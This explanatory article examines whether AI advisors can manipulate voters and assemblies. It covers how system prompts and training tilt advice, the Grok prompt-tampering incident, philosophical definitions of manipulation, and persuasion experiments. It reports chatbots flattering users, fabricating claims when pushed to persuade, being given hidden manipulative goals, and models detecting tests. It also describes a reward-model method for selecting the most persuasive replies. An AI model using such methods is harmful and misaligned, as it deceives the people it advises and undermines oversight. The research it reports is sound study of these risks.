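# Can AI advisors manipulate political decision-makers? Small assemblies and mass electorates compared

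## What does it mean for an AI to advise voters, lawmakers or officials?

An AI advisor is a conversational AI system that someone consults before forming a political view or making a political decision. The best-known systems are ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI). People use these general-purpose products for recipes and job applications as well as for politics. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours with ChatGPT preparing for the US midterm elections of November 2026. Johnson asked for a list of every race on the ballot, described his leanings, and then compared the candidates issue by issue.

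Such advice ranges from looking up facts to recommending a choice. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but that they were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures. Some users get a specific recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two in a mayoral primary. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a council member, Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman took the top two places.

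A lawmaker would ask an AI advisor for other things. In *Machine Advisors*, the philosopher Petr Špecián (2024) expects such systems to help representatives understand specialists' language, steer the conversation towards what they need to know, and combine findings from several disciplines. An official might want the same help with a briefing or a draft rule. In all these cases the advisor has to select, rank and frame material as well as report it, so a reply can favour one side without containing anything false. Špecián therefore rejects an "accuracy only" notion of advice.

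### How a system arrives at its answer

Development starts with pre-training, in which developers feed very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, to a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units. The network predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when a prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, and it reflects a wide range of political opinion because its training text does.

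Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further towards wanted behaviour. Developers may train it on example answers or use reinforcement learning, which uses scores to reward some outputs and penalise others. The scores often come from people who compare replies. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a variant, "character training", which rewards responses that reflect a chosen set of values and traits. One aim is for Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth.

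Whoever runs the finished service then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every conversation and that users do not normally see. Anthropic's system prompt includes instructions on political neutrality. Changing a system prompt does not require retraining the model.

An AI model's training text ends at some date, so it contains nothing about a candidate who entered the race later. Web search can fill this gap by fetching current pages and adding them to the model's input. When Anthropic tested two of its models on more than 600 questions about the midterms, they searched the web 92% and 95% of the time and relied on older material for the remaining answers. A company can also build in a particular source. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes supplying ChatGPT with registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation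 that compiles them with state and local officials.

When Johnson typed a question about a Senate candidate, the model received one long text containing the system prompt, the conversation so far, any fetched web pages and the question, and it produced a reply token by token. Links may show which pages it drew on, but readers can't tell from the reply how much post-training or the hidden instructions in the system prompt shaped a given sentence.

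### Who or what can tilt the advice

In May 2025 a change to one of these ingredients became publicly visible. Grok, which answers users publicly on Musk's social network X, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) calls the claims false. The conversations ranged from baseball to sinus treatments, and 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

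xAI's explanation was that at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company added that the change had circumvented its review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. Grok itself had produced a different account. The news site SpaceDaily quotes a reply in which it attributed the topic to instructions from its "creators at xAI". A chatbot's description of its own workings is poor evidence, since it can be as invented as any other output, and the company's statement confirms the altered prompt without settling who wanted it. xAI promised to publish its prompts and to set up round-the-clock monitoring. It had blamed an earlier incident, in February, on the same cause, according to The Decoder (2025).

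A single edit thus affected a whole service within hours. People noticed it because the answers were absurd, bringing up South African politics in response to questions about baseball. An instruction to stress some arguments over others, and only when the subject came up, would have been much harder to notice.

The person who writes a prompt also does not fully control the model's output. In July 2025 Grok produced a run of toxic posts, and xAI removed a directive from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". Hall thought the prompt changes had made Grok more likely to reproduce toxic content, which was unsurprising because the model was initially trained on unfiltered online data.

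xAI was both the developer of Grok and the organisation deploying it. These are often separate parties with separate means. A developer shapes the model in training, and cannot avoid some political choices there, such as when a model should take a side and when it should set out several. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, review studies that gave models multiple-choice political questionnaires. After certain kinds of fine-tuning, the models leaned libertarian and progressive. Later work found that forced choices represent everyday use badly, and that the same kinds of model give balanced answers when they can reply freely. The size of any built-in slant is therefore uncertain, but developers' judgements enter the advice either way. Špecián calls the danger "value imposition": the builders' values reach a political decision through a service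 they provide.

An organisation that deploys someone else's model can bias it without retraining it. A party, a ministry or a parliament's own research service could do so with a system prompt. For example, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot on two commercially developed models and instructed it to argue against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone.

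If the system searches the web, outsiders can influence its answers without having access to it. They can publish pages written for AI systems to find and repeat, a practice called "generative engine optimization". In principle, publishers can also tilt answers by withholding content. If reliable publishers block automated access to their sites, the system has to answer from whatever is left. Velez and colleagues think biased sources could have larger effects than the prompt they tested, though they did not measure this.

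Users' own views can also shape the advice they get, through sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Summerfield and colleagues trace it to post-training, in which the people giving feedback tend to reward replies that echo their own sentiments. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that users may come away "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Sycophancy can arise without anyone intending it, and it pushes different users in different directions.

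The last candidate is the model itself, if training has given it aims that nobody chose and it uses its advice to further them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, based on evidence published before December 2025, judged that systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control. That judgement carries less weight a year later because the field changes quickly. The report also noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes such aims harder to rule out by testing. A milder version of the problem can arise even if the model has no aims. Špecián points out that a model's answers come from an opaque interplay between its designers' wishes and its inner workings, and a slant may emerge that neither designers nor deployers put there.

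### Assemblies and mass electorates

How much a slanted answer matters depends on who receives it. An assembly is a body small enough for its members to discuss a question before they vote, such as a parliament, a council, a committee, or a citizens' assembly, whose members are usually ordinary people chosen by lot. A mass electorate is all the voters in an election or referendum, most of whom never discuss the question with one another.

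A small assembly is easier to manipulate than a mass electorate in one way and harder in another. To change five percent of votes, a manipulator must persuade 10 members of a 200-seat assembly, or half a million people in an electorate of ten million. Ten people are easier to reach, and it makes sense to put far more effort into persuading each one. But their 190 colleagues can ask where a figure came from. Such questioning is part of deliberation, a discussion in which members give reasons, question them and may change their minds before deciding.

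One assembly member's vote has a fair chance of deciding a close division, which gives the member a reason to check the advice behind it. One ballot in ten million almost never decides anything, so a voter gains little by checking, though some, like Johnson, spend hours on it anyway. Elected members also usually vote on the record and have to defend the result, while voters cast a secret ballot and don't have to explain their choice to anyone.

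Real assemblies and electorates fit these types only loosely. A member who follows the party line may deliberate very little, voters do argue about referendums with their families, and members of an assembly drawn by lot don't face re-election. Officials fit neither type. Many decide alone or prepare a decision for a minister, and superiors, auditors and courts hold them to account.

Špecián models an assembly of several hundred elected representatives who consult AI advisors, deliberate among themselves and then vote by majority. He thinks manipulation should be less of a risk there than in general elections, mainly because the representatives deliberate. His article does not otherwise cover general elections, so the comparison is more a conjecture than a finding. It needs to be tested at each point where biased advice might fail to change a decision.

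### Four steps from advice to decision

There are four such points. The first is exposure, meaning whether and how often a person encounters the attempted influence. The second is its effect on each person who encounters it. The third is correction, where discussion either reveals an error or spreads it. The fourth is the counting of votes, which either turns many changed opinions into one decision or leaves the outcome unchanged.

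A rough formula ties them together. Let *e* be the share of people exposed, *p* the share of those who switch to the manipulator's side, and *c* the share of the switchers whom discussion brings back. The net shift in the vote is then

*e* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

and it changes the outcome only if it exceeds half the gap between the two sides, because every switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

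Some invented numbers show how this works. In a referendum with ten million voters, suppose that 30% are exposed, 5% of those switch, and nobody discusses anything. The shift is 150,000 votes, or 1.5 percentage points, which overturns a result of 51 to 49 but not one of 52 to 48. In an assembly of 200, suppose that 60% consult the tilted advisor, 10% of those switch, and discussion brings half of them back. Twelve members switch and six return, leaving a net change of six, which is enough to turn 105–95 into 99–101. In this example the assembly's vote shifts more despite its deliberation, because a larger share of its members used the advisor and those who did were more likely to switch. Other numbers would reverse the comparison, so the question is empirical.

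The formula also treats the steps as independent, but members whom an AI has persuaded may then persuade colleagues who never consulted it. In that case, *c* is negative and discussion enlarges the shift.

### How researchers measure an effect

People who change their minds after talking to a chatbot might have changed them anyway. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants to a treatment group or an untreated control group and compare the two afterwards. If the groups are large, the difference between them is the effect of the treatment, within a calculable margin of error.

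The experiment by Velez and colleagues measured attitude change in standard deviations, as is usual. Its 3,160 participants used a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot slipped arguments against their view of basic income into conversations about other things (stealth persuasion). Another group used an ordinary chatbot and ended with a single conversation in which an AI openly argued with them (overt persuasion). A control group received neither treatment. The stealth treatment moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the overt conversation by 0.36.

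A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and researchers use it to compare results from different questionnaires. In this study it was about 1.4 points on a five-point scale. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the group past about 14 in every 100 of the others, while a shift of 0.034 moves them past one or two.

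Percentage points are easier to relate to votes. A rise in support from 40% to 44% is four percentage points, but a 10% increase. Velez and colleagues converted their results by counting support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour, and any neutral or opposed answer as a vote against. By this measure, the stealth effect was 1 percentage point and the overt effect was 21. The 95% confidence interval for the stealth effect, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the effect could easily be zero. The results also depend on where the line between for and against is drawn, since a move from strong to mild opposition doesn't count as a change.

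The average may also cover different people. The figure of 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, an average over everyone assigned to the treatment, including the four in ten participants in the stealth group who never came across the chatbot's arguments. To estimate the effect on those the arguments reached, Velez and colleagues divided it by 0.51, because assignment had raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points. That gives 0.068, assuming that assignment had no effect on people the arguments didn't reach.

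An intent-to-treat effect measured in ordinary use already accounts for how many people are exposed, so multiplying it by an exposure rate would count exposure twice. Most persuasion experiments, however, pay people to hold the conversation, so nearly everyone is exposed. Their results measure only the conversation's effect on people who have it, and we can infer little about an election from them without estimating how many voters would have had that conversation unpaid.

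## When does an AI's influence count as manipulation?

An experiment can show that a conversation changed people's minds without showing whether it did so fairly. If one voter turns against a basic income after learning what it would cost, and another does so because the chatbot made up the cost, both add equally to the average effect.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a distinction that experts often draw between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on honest arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, whereas manipulation influences people without their full awareness or understanding. Philosophers have tried to define this distinction more exactly. Their proposals mostly agree about lies but differ on some cases that matter for political advice, such as a good argument from a concealed source.

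### The main accounts

One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this with subliminal advertising, which, if it worked as well as its reputation suggests, would make people buy a drink without weighing the choice. Under a strict reading, the proposal covers very little, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip or believes an exaggerated promise does think about what to do. If "bypassing" includes every non-rational influence, the proposal covers too much, including graphic pictures of smoking's effects on the body and a smart suit at a job interview.

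Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, by dwelling on something that matters less to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago fits this account well, since he fills Othello with unwarranted suspicion and then rage. Supporters disagree about whose standards apply. Noggle's early version used the manipulator's own, so a campaigner who spreads a false story in good faith manipulates nobody. Others go by whether the belief or emotion is in fact faulty.

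Nagging is the best counterexample to the trickery view. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day for a month deceives no one, yet many people would call this manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle answers in a 2025 book that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. That may be true of some parents, but others decide that buying the phone is worth it to stop the nagging.

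*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The weakness may be a common bias, such as relying too heavily on the first number one hears, or a private fear. The influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand what influenced their decision. The paper discusses targeted advertising, but the definition also suits chatbots, whose users can't see the system prompt.

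Open manipulation is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. In one example, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip even though she knows what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that such people usually try to hide their strategy and fail. That reply fits less easily with a case in Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation*. A marketing expert approaching her thirtieth birthday sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and who profits from it, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

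Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. Whether a salesman has manipulated a customer would then depend on how alert the customer was, and governments could try to abolish manipulation by educating the public without changing how salesmen behave.

On Klenk's own account, someone acts manipulatively by trying to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons that person may have for it. A manipulator may use a good reason, but only because it works. Klenk first called this "careless" influence and later "indifference". *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that "careless" suggested lazy people instead of scheming ones.

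Under this account, the father, the salesman and the baby advertisements are manipulative, but so are parents who get a small child to do something by whatever means works. Klenk accepts this and treats manipulation as a neutral category that is often permissible and may even include some coercion. The drawback is that calling an AI advisor manipulative would no longer be a criticism in itself.

Some philosophers conclude that no definition will work. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that cases resemble the clearest examples of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether that feature is a problem.

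### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Iago intends to deceive Othello, but it is unclear whether a language model intends anything by its replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests versions of an online platform and keeps the ones that get more people to vote for a certain candidate. The algorithm could well end up using methods we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

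If manipulation means bypassing reason, a machine can do it, because only the effect on the target counts. Noggle's 1996 definition requires an attempt, and the hidden-influence definition contains the word "intentionally", so both need someone with a purpose. That could be whoever wrote the slanted system prompt a chatbot is following, but there may be no such person when a chatbot's sycophancy is an unintended result of its training.

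Klenk's account requires an aim, but not necessarily a conscious one. The blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes considering all non-accidental influence, and explains an automated system's aim by what it optimises for. Klenk (2020), in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, argues that algorithms that choose posts for social media feeds manipulate their users, because their influence is not aimed at revealing the users' reasons. A chatbot trained to win approval also fits this description.

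What a chatbot optimises for depends on what its training rewards. If developers reward replies that give users evidence that stands up to checking, revealing reasons is part of what the system optimises for, whether or not it has a mind. On this reading, not every machine is indifferent to our reasons in the way a thermostat is, and we can find out whether a chatbot is by examining its training and behaviour.

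Some philosophers compromise by holding that machines manipulate only in a looser sense of the word. Another compromise is to attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. Marcia Baron similarly argues that a person can manipulate through recklessness about the means, without consciously planning to mislead. Attributing manipulation to designers also leaves someone responsible when a chatbot flatters its users, even if nobody intended it to.

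### Harmful process and harmful outcome

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, largely avoid the problem of intention by defining manipulative *outputs*. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
2. It does this by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
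3. It is likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making.

A rationally persuasive output meets the first condition by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A single conversation can include both rational persuasion and manipulation, as when a fitness coach cites research on exercise and also shames the client.

El-Sayed and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to someone's autonomy or judgement, whatever happens afterwards. Outcome harm comes from the belief or action that results. Manipulation always involves process harm and may cause outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but its outcome can still be bad. For example, one person may use good arguments to persuade another to cook a nutritious meal for a child, when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

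In politics, too, manipulation and harm can occur separately. If an honest, careful briefing convinces a council to postpone work on its flood defences and the river floods that winter, the outcome is harmful, although nobody manipulated the council. If an invented statistic wins a majority for a bus line that succeeds, the town is better off, but the members who believed the statistic could not base their decision on the facts.

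El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm partly because people agree about it more readily. This reason is even stronger in politics, where opponents disagree about which outcomes are harmful. Supporters and opponents of a rent cap, for example, can both object to a forged study. By contrast, the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and the bus line would hardly meet that condition.

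*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) turned the distinction into two measurements. The Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on public policy, finance and health in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, talked to the model for at least five exchanges, and rated it again. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. For some participants, they also instructed it to use specific manipulative techniques, while for others they instructed it not to deceive or invent misinformation. A control group read information cards, which were also chosen to favour one side.

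Akbulut and colleagues measured process harm by counting manipulative techniques in the model's replies. As a stand-in for outcome harm, they measured how far beliefs and behaviour changed compared with the control group. The model could manipulate when told to, and it changed beliefs and behaviour, but the frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. They call the second measure "persuasive" efficacy because fair arguments may have produced some of the change. The same caution applies to any experiment that measures only opinions before and after a conversation.

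### Four cases

An invented example shows where the accounts diverge. A landlords' association sets up an AI advisor and instructs it to argue against rent caps. A council member who is unsure about a proposed cap asks it for advice. Consider four possible replies:

- **A fabricated statistic.** The advisor claims that a cap halved the supply of flats in another city. It made the figure up.
- **A one-sided briefing.** Every statement is true, but the advisor leaves out all the evidence in favour of caps.
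- **A flattering answer.** The advisor tells the member that having doubts about the cap shows a rare grasp of economics.
- **A sound argument with a hidden sponsor.** The advisor gives a good argument against the cap, deals fairly with the other side, and conceals who pays for it.

| Reply | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Hidden influence | Indifference | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
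| Fabricated statistic | Not strictly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided briefing | No | Yes, if it distorts the member's view of what matters | Yes, if the selection is hidden and exploits a bias | Depends on why the association chose the material | Yes, if it degrades the decision |
| Flattering answer | Yes, on the looser reading | Yes, if the praise is undeserved | Yes, if the member doesn't see what the praise is for | Yes | Yes, if it exploits the member's trust |
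| Sound argument, hidden sponsor | No | Not through the argument | Borderline | Depends on whether a bad argument would have done as well | No, judging by the argument |

Oddly, the strict bypassing view may not count even the fabricated statistic as manipulation, because the member may reason perfectly well from a false premise. Intention also matters. If the association had wanted an accurate briefing and the model had produced the false figure by accident, nobody would have attempted a trick or hidden an influence. The output could still be manipulative as El-Sayed and colleagues define it, because it would misrepresent information.

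Whether the one-sided briefing is manipulative depends largely on its label. Under the heading "The case against rent caps", it is ordinary advocacy, and the member knows to look for the other side. If the advisor presents it as a summary of the evidence, its true sentences create a false impression. El-Sayed and colleagues call this "cherry-picking". They rank the group of techniques it belongs to as an intermediate risk, alongside the group that includes flattery and below outright deception.

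The accounts disagree most about the hidden sponsor. The member has heard good reasons, and they would be just as good if a tenants' union had paid for them. On Klenk's account, the verdict depends on whether the association wanted to give real reasons or would have used any argument that worked, and the member can't observe this. The hidden-influence definition also requires a weakness to exploit, and misplaced trust in a neutral-looking source might be one. Newer definitions in AI research are stricter. For Akbulut and colleagues, rational persuasion requires transparent goals, which this advisor lacks. The member also lacks the "full awareness" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition.

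The stricter definitions have some merit, because council members can rarely check everything. If they knew that landlords had paid for the advice, they would know where to look for omissions. They lose little by not knowing if the argument really is complete, but concealing the payment would also make the flaws in a bad argument harder to find.

A workable definition of manipulation in political advice is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. This includes fabricated statistics, slanted briefings that pass for balanced ones, and flattery that takes the place of thinking. It includes a hidden sponsor's influence only if the assembly member relied on the advisor's apparent neutrality rather than its argument. The definition fits nagging and other open pressure less well. This is a gap, but a smaller one when people choose to consult the advisor and can stop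 at any time.

### Deliberation as a standard

Checking every conversation against such a definition would take a lot of work and many contestable judgements. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) suggests testing instead whether talking to an AI moves people's opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll does.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens about a set of proposals and give them vetted, balanced briefing material. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree. They are in effect an assembly drawn by lot, but they finish by answering the survey again instead of taking a binding vote. The change in the average answer is meant to show how the public's views would shift if people had the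 time and resources to think the matter through.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls in the United States between 2019 and 2023. The proposals ranged from taxing capital gains like wages to ranked-choice voting, and six of the twelve topics concerned chatbot design. The researchers recruited 4,088 US participants online and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, while the control group talked to it about travel. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the system prompt for the policy conversations contained only an instruction not to disclose the model's name or maker, so the experiment tested the models' default behaviour and not what they do when an operator wants to persuade.

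The conversations lasted ten minutes on average. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on those about chatbots. These figures count movement in both directions and include the small changes people make whenever they answer a question twice. The average change on each proposal tended to match the change in the original poll. If there were no relationship, an association this strong would occur by chance about 2% of the time for the political proposals and 1% for the others. The control group showed no clear association, but it was only a third as large, so it provided a weaker test. The six models had similar effects.

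Deliberation in the polls had brought participants' opinions closer together and narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. After the chatbot conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out than before, though not significantly more so than in the control group, and the partisan gap had barely changed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason but did not test it. Another difference is that poll participants had to listen to people who disagreed with them, while each participant in the experiment talked to a chatbot alone.

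Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because people can accept deliberation as a fair process without agreeing on what its outcome should be. But the experiment compares only the outcomes of the two processes, and they concede that similar changes in opinion don't show that similar mechanisms produced them. Suppose a deliberative poll had increased support for ranked-choice voting. A chatbot that invented a study in its favour would score well because it moved opinion the same way. If a chatbot instead changed people's minds with a sound argument against it that the poll's participants never heard, it would score badly. Hewitt and colleagues recognise that the benchmark can penalise sound arguments, and recommend investigating large differences one by one. They also advise against training models to match the polls.

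Using many proposals offers some protection, since random falsehoods would not keep matching the polls, but a consistent bias might. If deliberation happened to move opinion mostly towards one party's positions, a chatbot that favoured that party would match the polls without informing anyone. The benchmark would also miss an advisor that is honest about 64 proposals but deceives people about the one its operator cares about. Someone would have to read what the advisor told people to catch this.

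## How far can one conversation with an AI move a person's political views?

Most experiments on AI and political opinion study overt persuasion. Participants give their view on a question, chat by text with a model instructed to change that view, and then give their view again. The results are evidence about the second of the four steps from advice to decision, the effect on each person exposed.

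*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. As first published, the paper lists 76,977 UK adults and more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with 19 language models. In each conversation, a model argued for one of 707 positions on British political issues, balanced between left and right, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

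Averaged over the versions tested, a conversation moved answers 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. That average could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, so it doesn't mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides. Some of the effect came from the back-and-forth itself, since a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points and a conversation with the same model moved it about three points further.

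### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models trained with different amounts of computing power, the largest with more than ten thousand times as much as the smallest. Each tenfold increase was associated with a 1.6-point gain in persuasion. By that estimate, a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power as the best ones in the study would add 3.2 points to their 10.6-point effect.

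The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release, though both are probably the same size. Something in OpenAI's post-training therefore mattered more than a hundredfold increase in scale would have. OpenAI doesn't publish its methods in enough detail for outsiders to tell what it was.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of post-training models to persuade. They first trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier experiment, which made no reliable difference. They then used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 points that two openly available models achieved without it,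 but only 0.6 points on average for commercial models.

The method made a small open model, with 8 billion parameters, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size runs on a laptop, so a party or lobby group could build its own persuader without a leading developer's permission, and the developer's safeguards would not apply. The method is also close to a pure case of what Klenk calls indifference, since the software picks a reply for its predicted effect on opinion, whether or not it gives the reader a good reason.

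Changing the prompt is even easier. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight prompts, including a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructing the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from the basic instruction. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (relying on open questions and personal stories) did worse than the basic instruction, although many campaigners favour them.

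Tailoring arguments to the individual helped very little, adding an average of 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. The researchers gave models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age, gender and party. In earlier work, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference between tailored and generic messages from GPT-4, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage from tailoring.

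These results count against the common worry that AI will win elections by exploiting each voter's particular weaknesses. They are less reassuring for a small assembly. A lobbyist knows much more than a few demographic details about a council member, whose speeches, votes, donors and electoral prospects are often on record. None of these experiments gave a model that much information about a person, or tested it on someone influential enough to justify collecting it.

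### More claims, and more false ones

Prompts and post-training seem to have worked largely by raising information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. The fact-based prompt raised the newer GPT-4o's count from fewer than 10 claims to more than 25. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in effect across all experimental conditions and 75% among commercial models. However, the researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a reply's tone, length and structure.

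Many of the claims were wrong. A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 of them from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. But the fact-based prompt cut the accurate share from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one experiment. The more persuasive GPT-4o release was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the other.

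Combining the most effective methods shifted views by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. In those conversations the AI made 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. David Rand, a senior author on the paper, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them (Waldron 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

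The false claims may not be what made the models persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from comparing conditions, where false claims had no additional effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Greater persuasiveness also doesn't always come with lower accuracy. Among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, and training on successful dialogues improved accuracy without reducing persuasiveness.

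The fact-based prompt has not worked as well elsewhere. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested it in two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models, and found that overall it was no more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. It seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive. With GPT-5, the share of participants taking the model's side rose by 11 percentage points under the fact-based prompt, compared with 20 under the plain instruction. The fact-based prompt had also made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, though by a smaller amount.

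Chen and colleagues then had an AI model score 4,790 of the conversations for ten techniques. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable association with changes of mind. Suggesting a concrete step outside the chat, such as phoning a state representative, had the strongest association. This doesn't show that the suggestions caused the change, because a chatbot may well make them mainly to people who already seem to be changing their minds. Also, scoring the use of evidence from 1 to 5 is different from counting claims. The disagreement leaves it unclear which prompt works best for a given model, but it doesn't undermine the finding that all of them can persuade.

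### Candidates, ballot measures and advertisements

Attitudes to well-known politicians seem harder to change than opinions on policy. In a second paper from December 2025, summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during three national election campaigns. For the 2024 US presidential election, they asked 2,306 citizens how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly matched them with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful, stick to facts and acknowledge the participant's views, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

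The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Waldron reports that in 2025, among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved supporters of the other side much further, by about 10 points. The largest shift came in a smaller experiment, with about 500 people, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

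One plausible reason is that by the autumn of 2024 few Americans had much left to learn about Trump, while many in Massachusetts had probably never thought about the law on psychedelics. Scientific American also reports that people who knew less about politics were the most persuadable. But the campaigns differed in many other ways, and nobody assigned people to them at random. If familiarity is the reason, chatbots have the least influence in the elections that attract the most concern, and more in obscure ballot measures and judicial races. Claude's users were also most likely to ask for help deciding on those measures and races.

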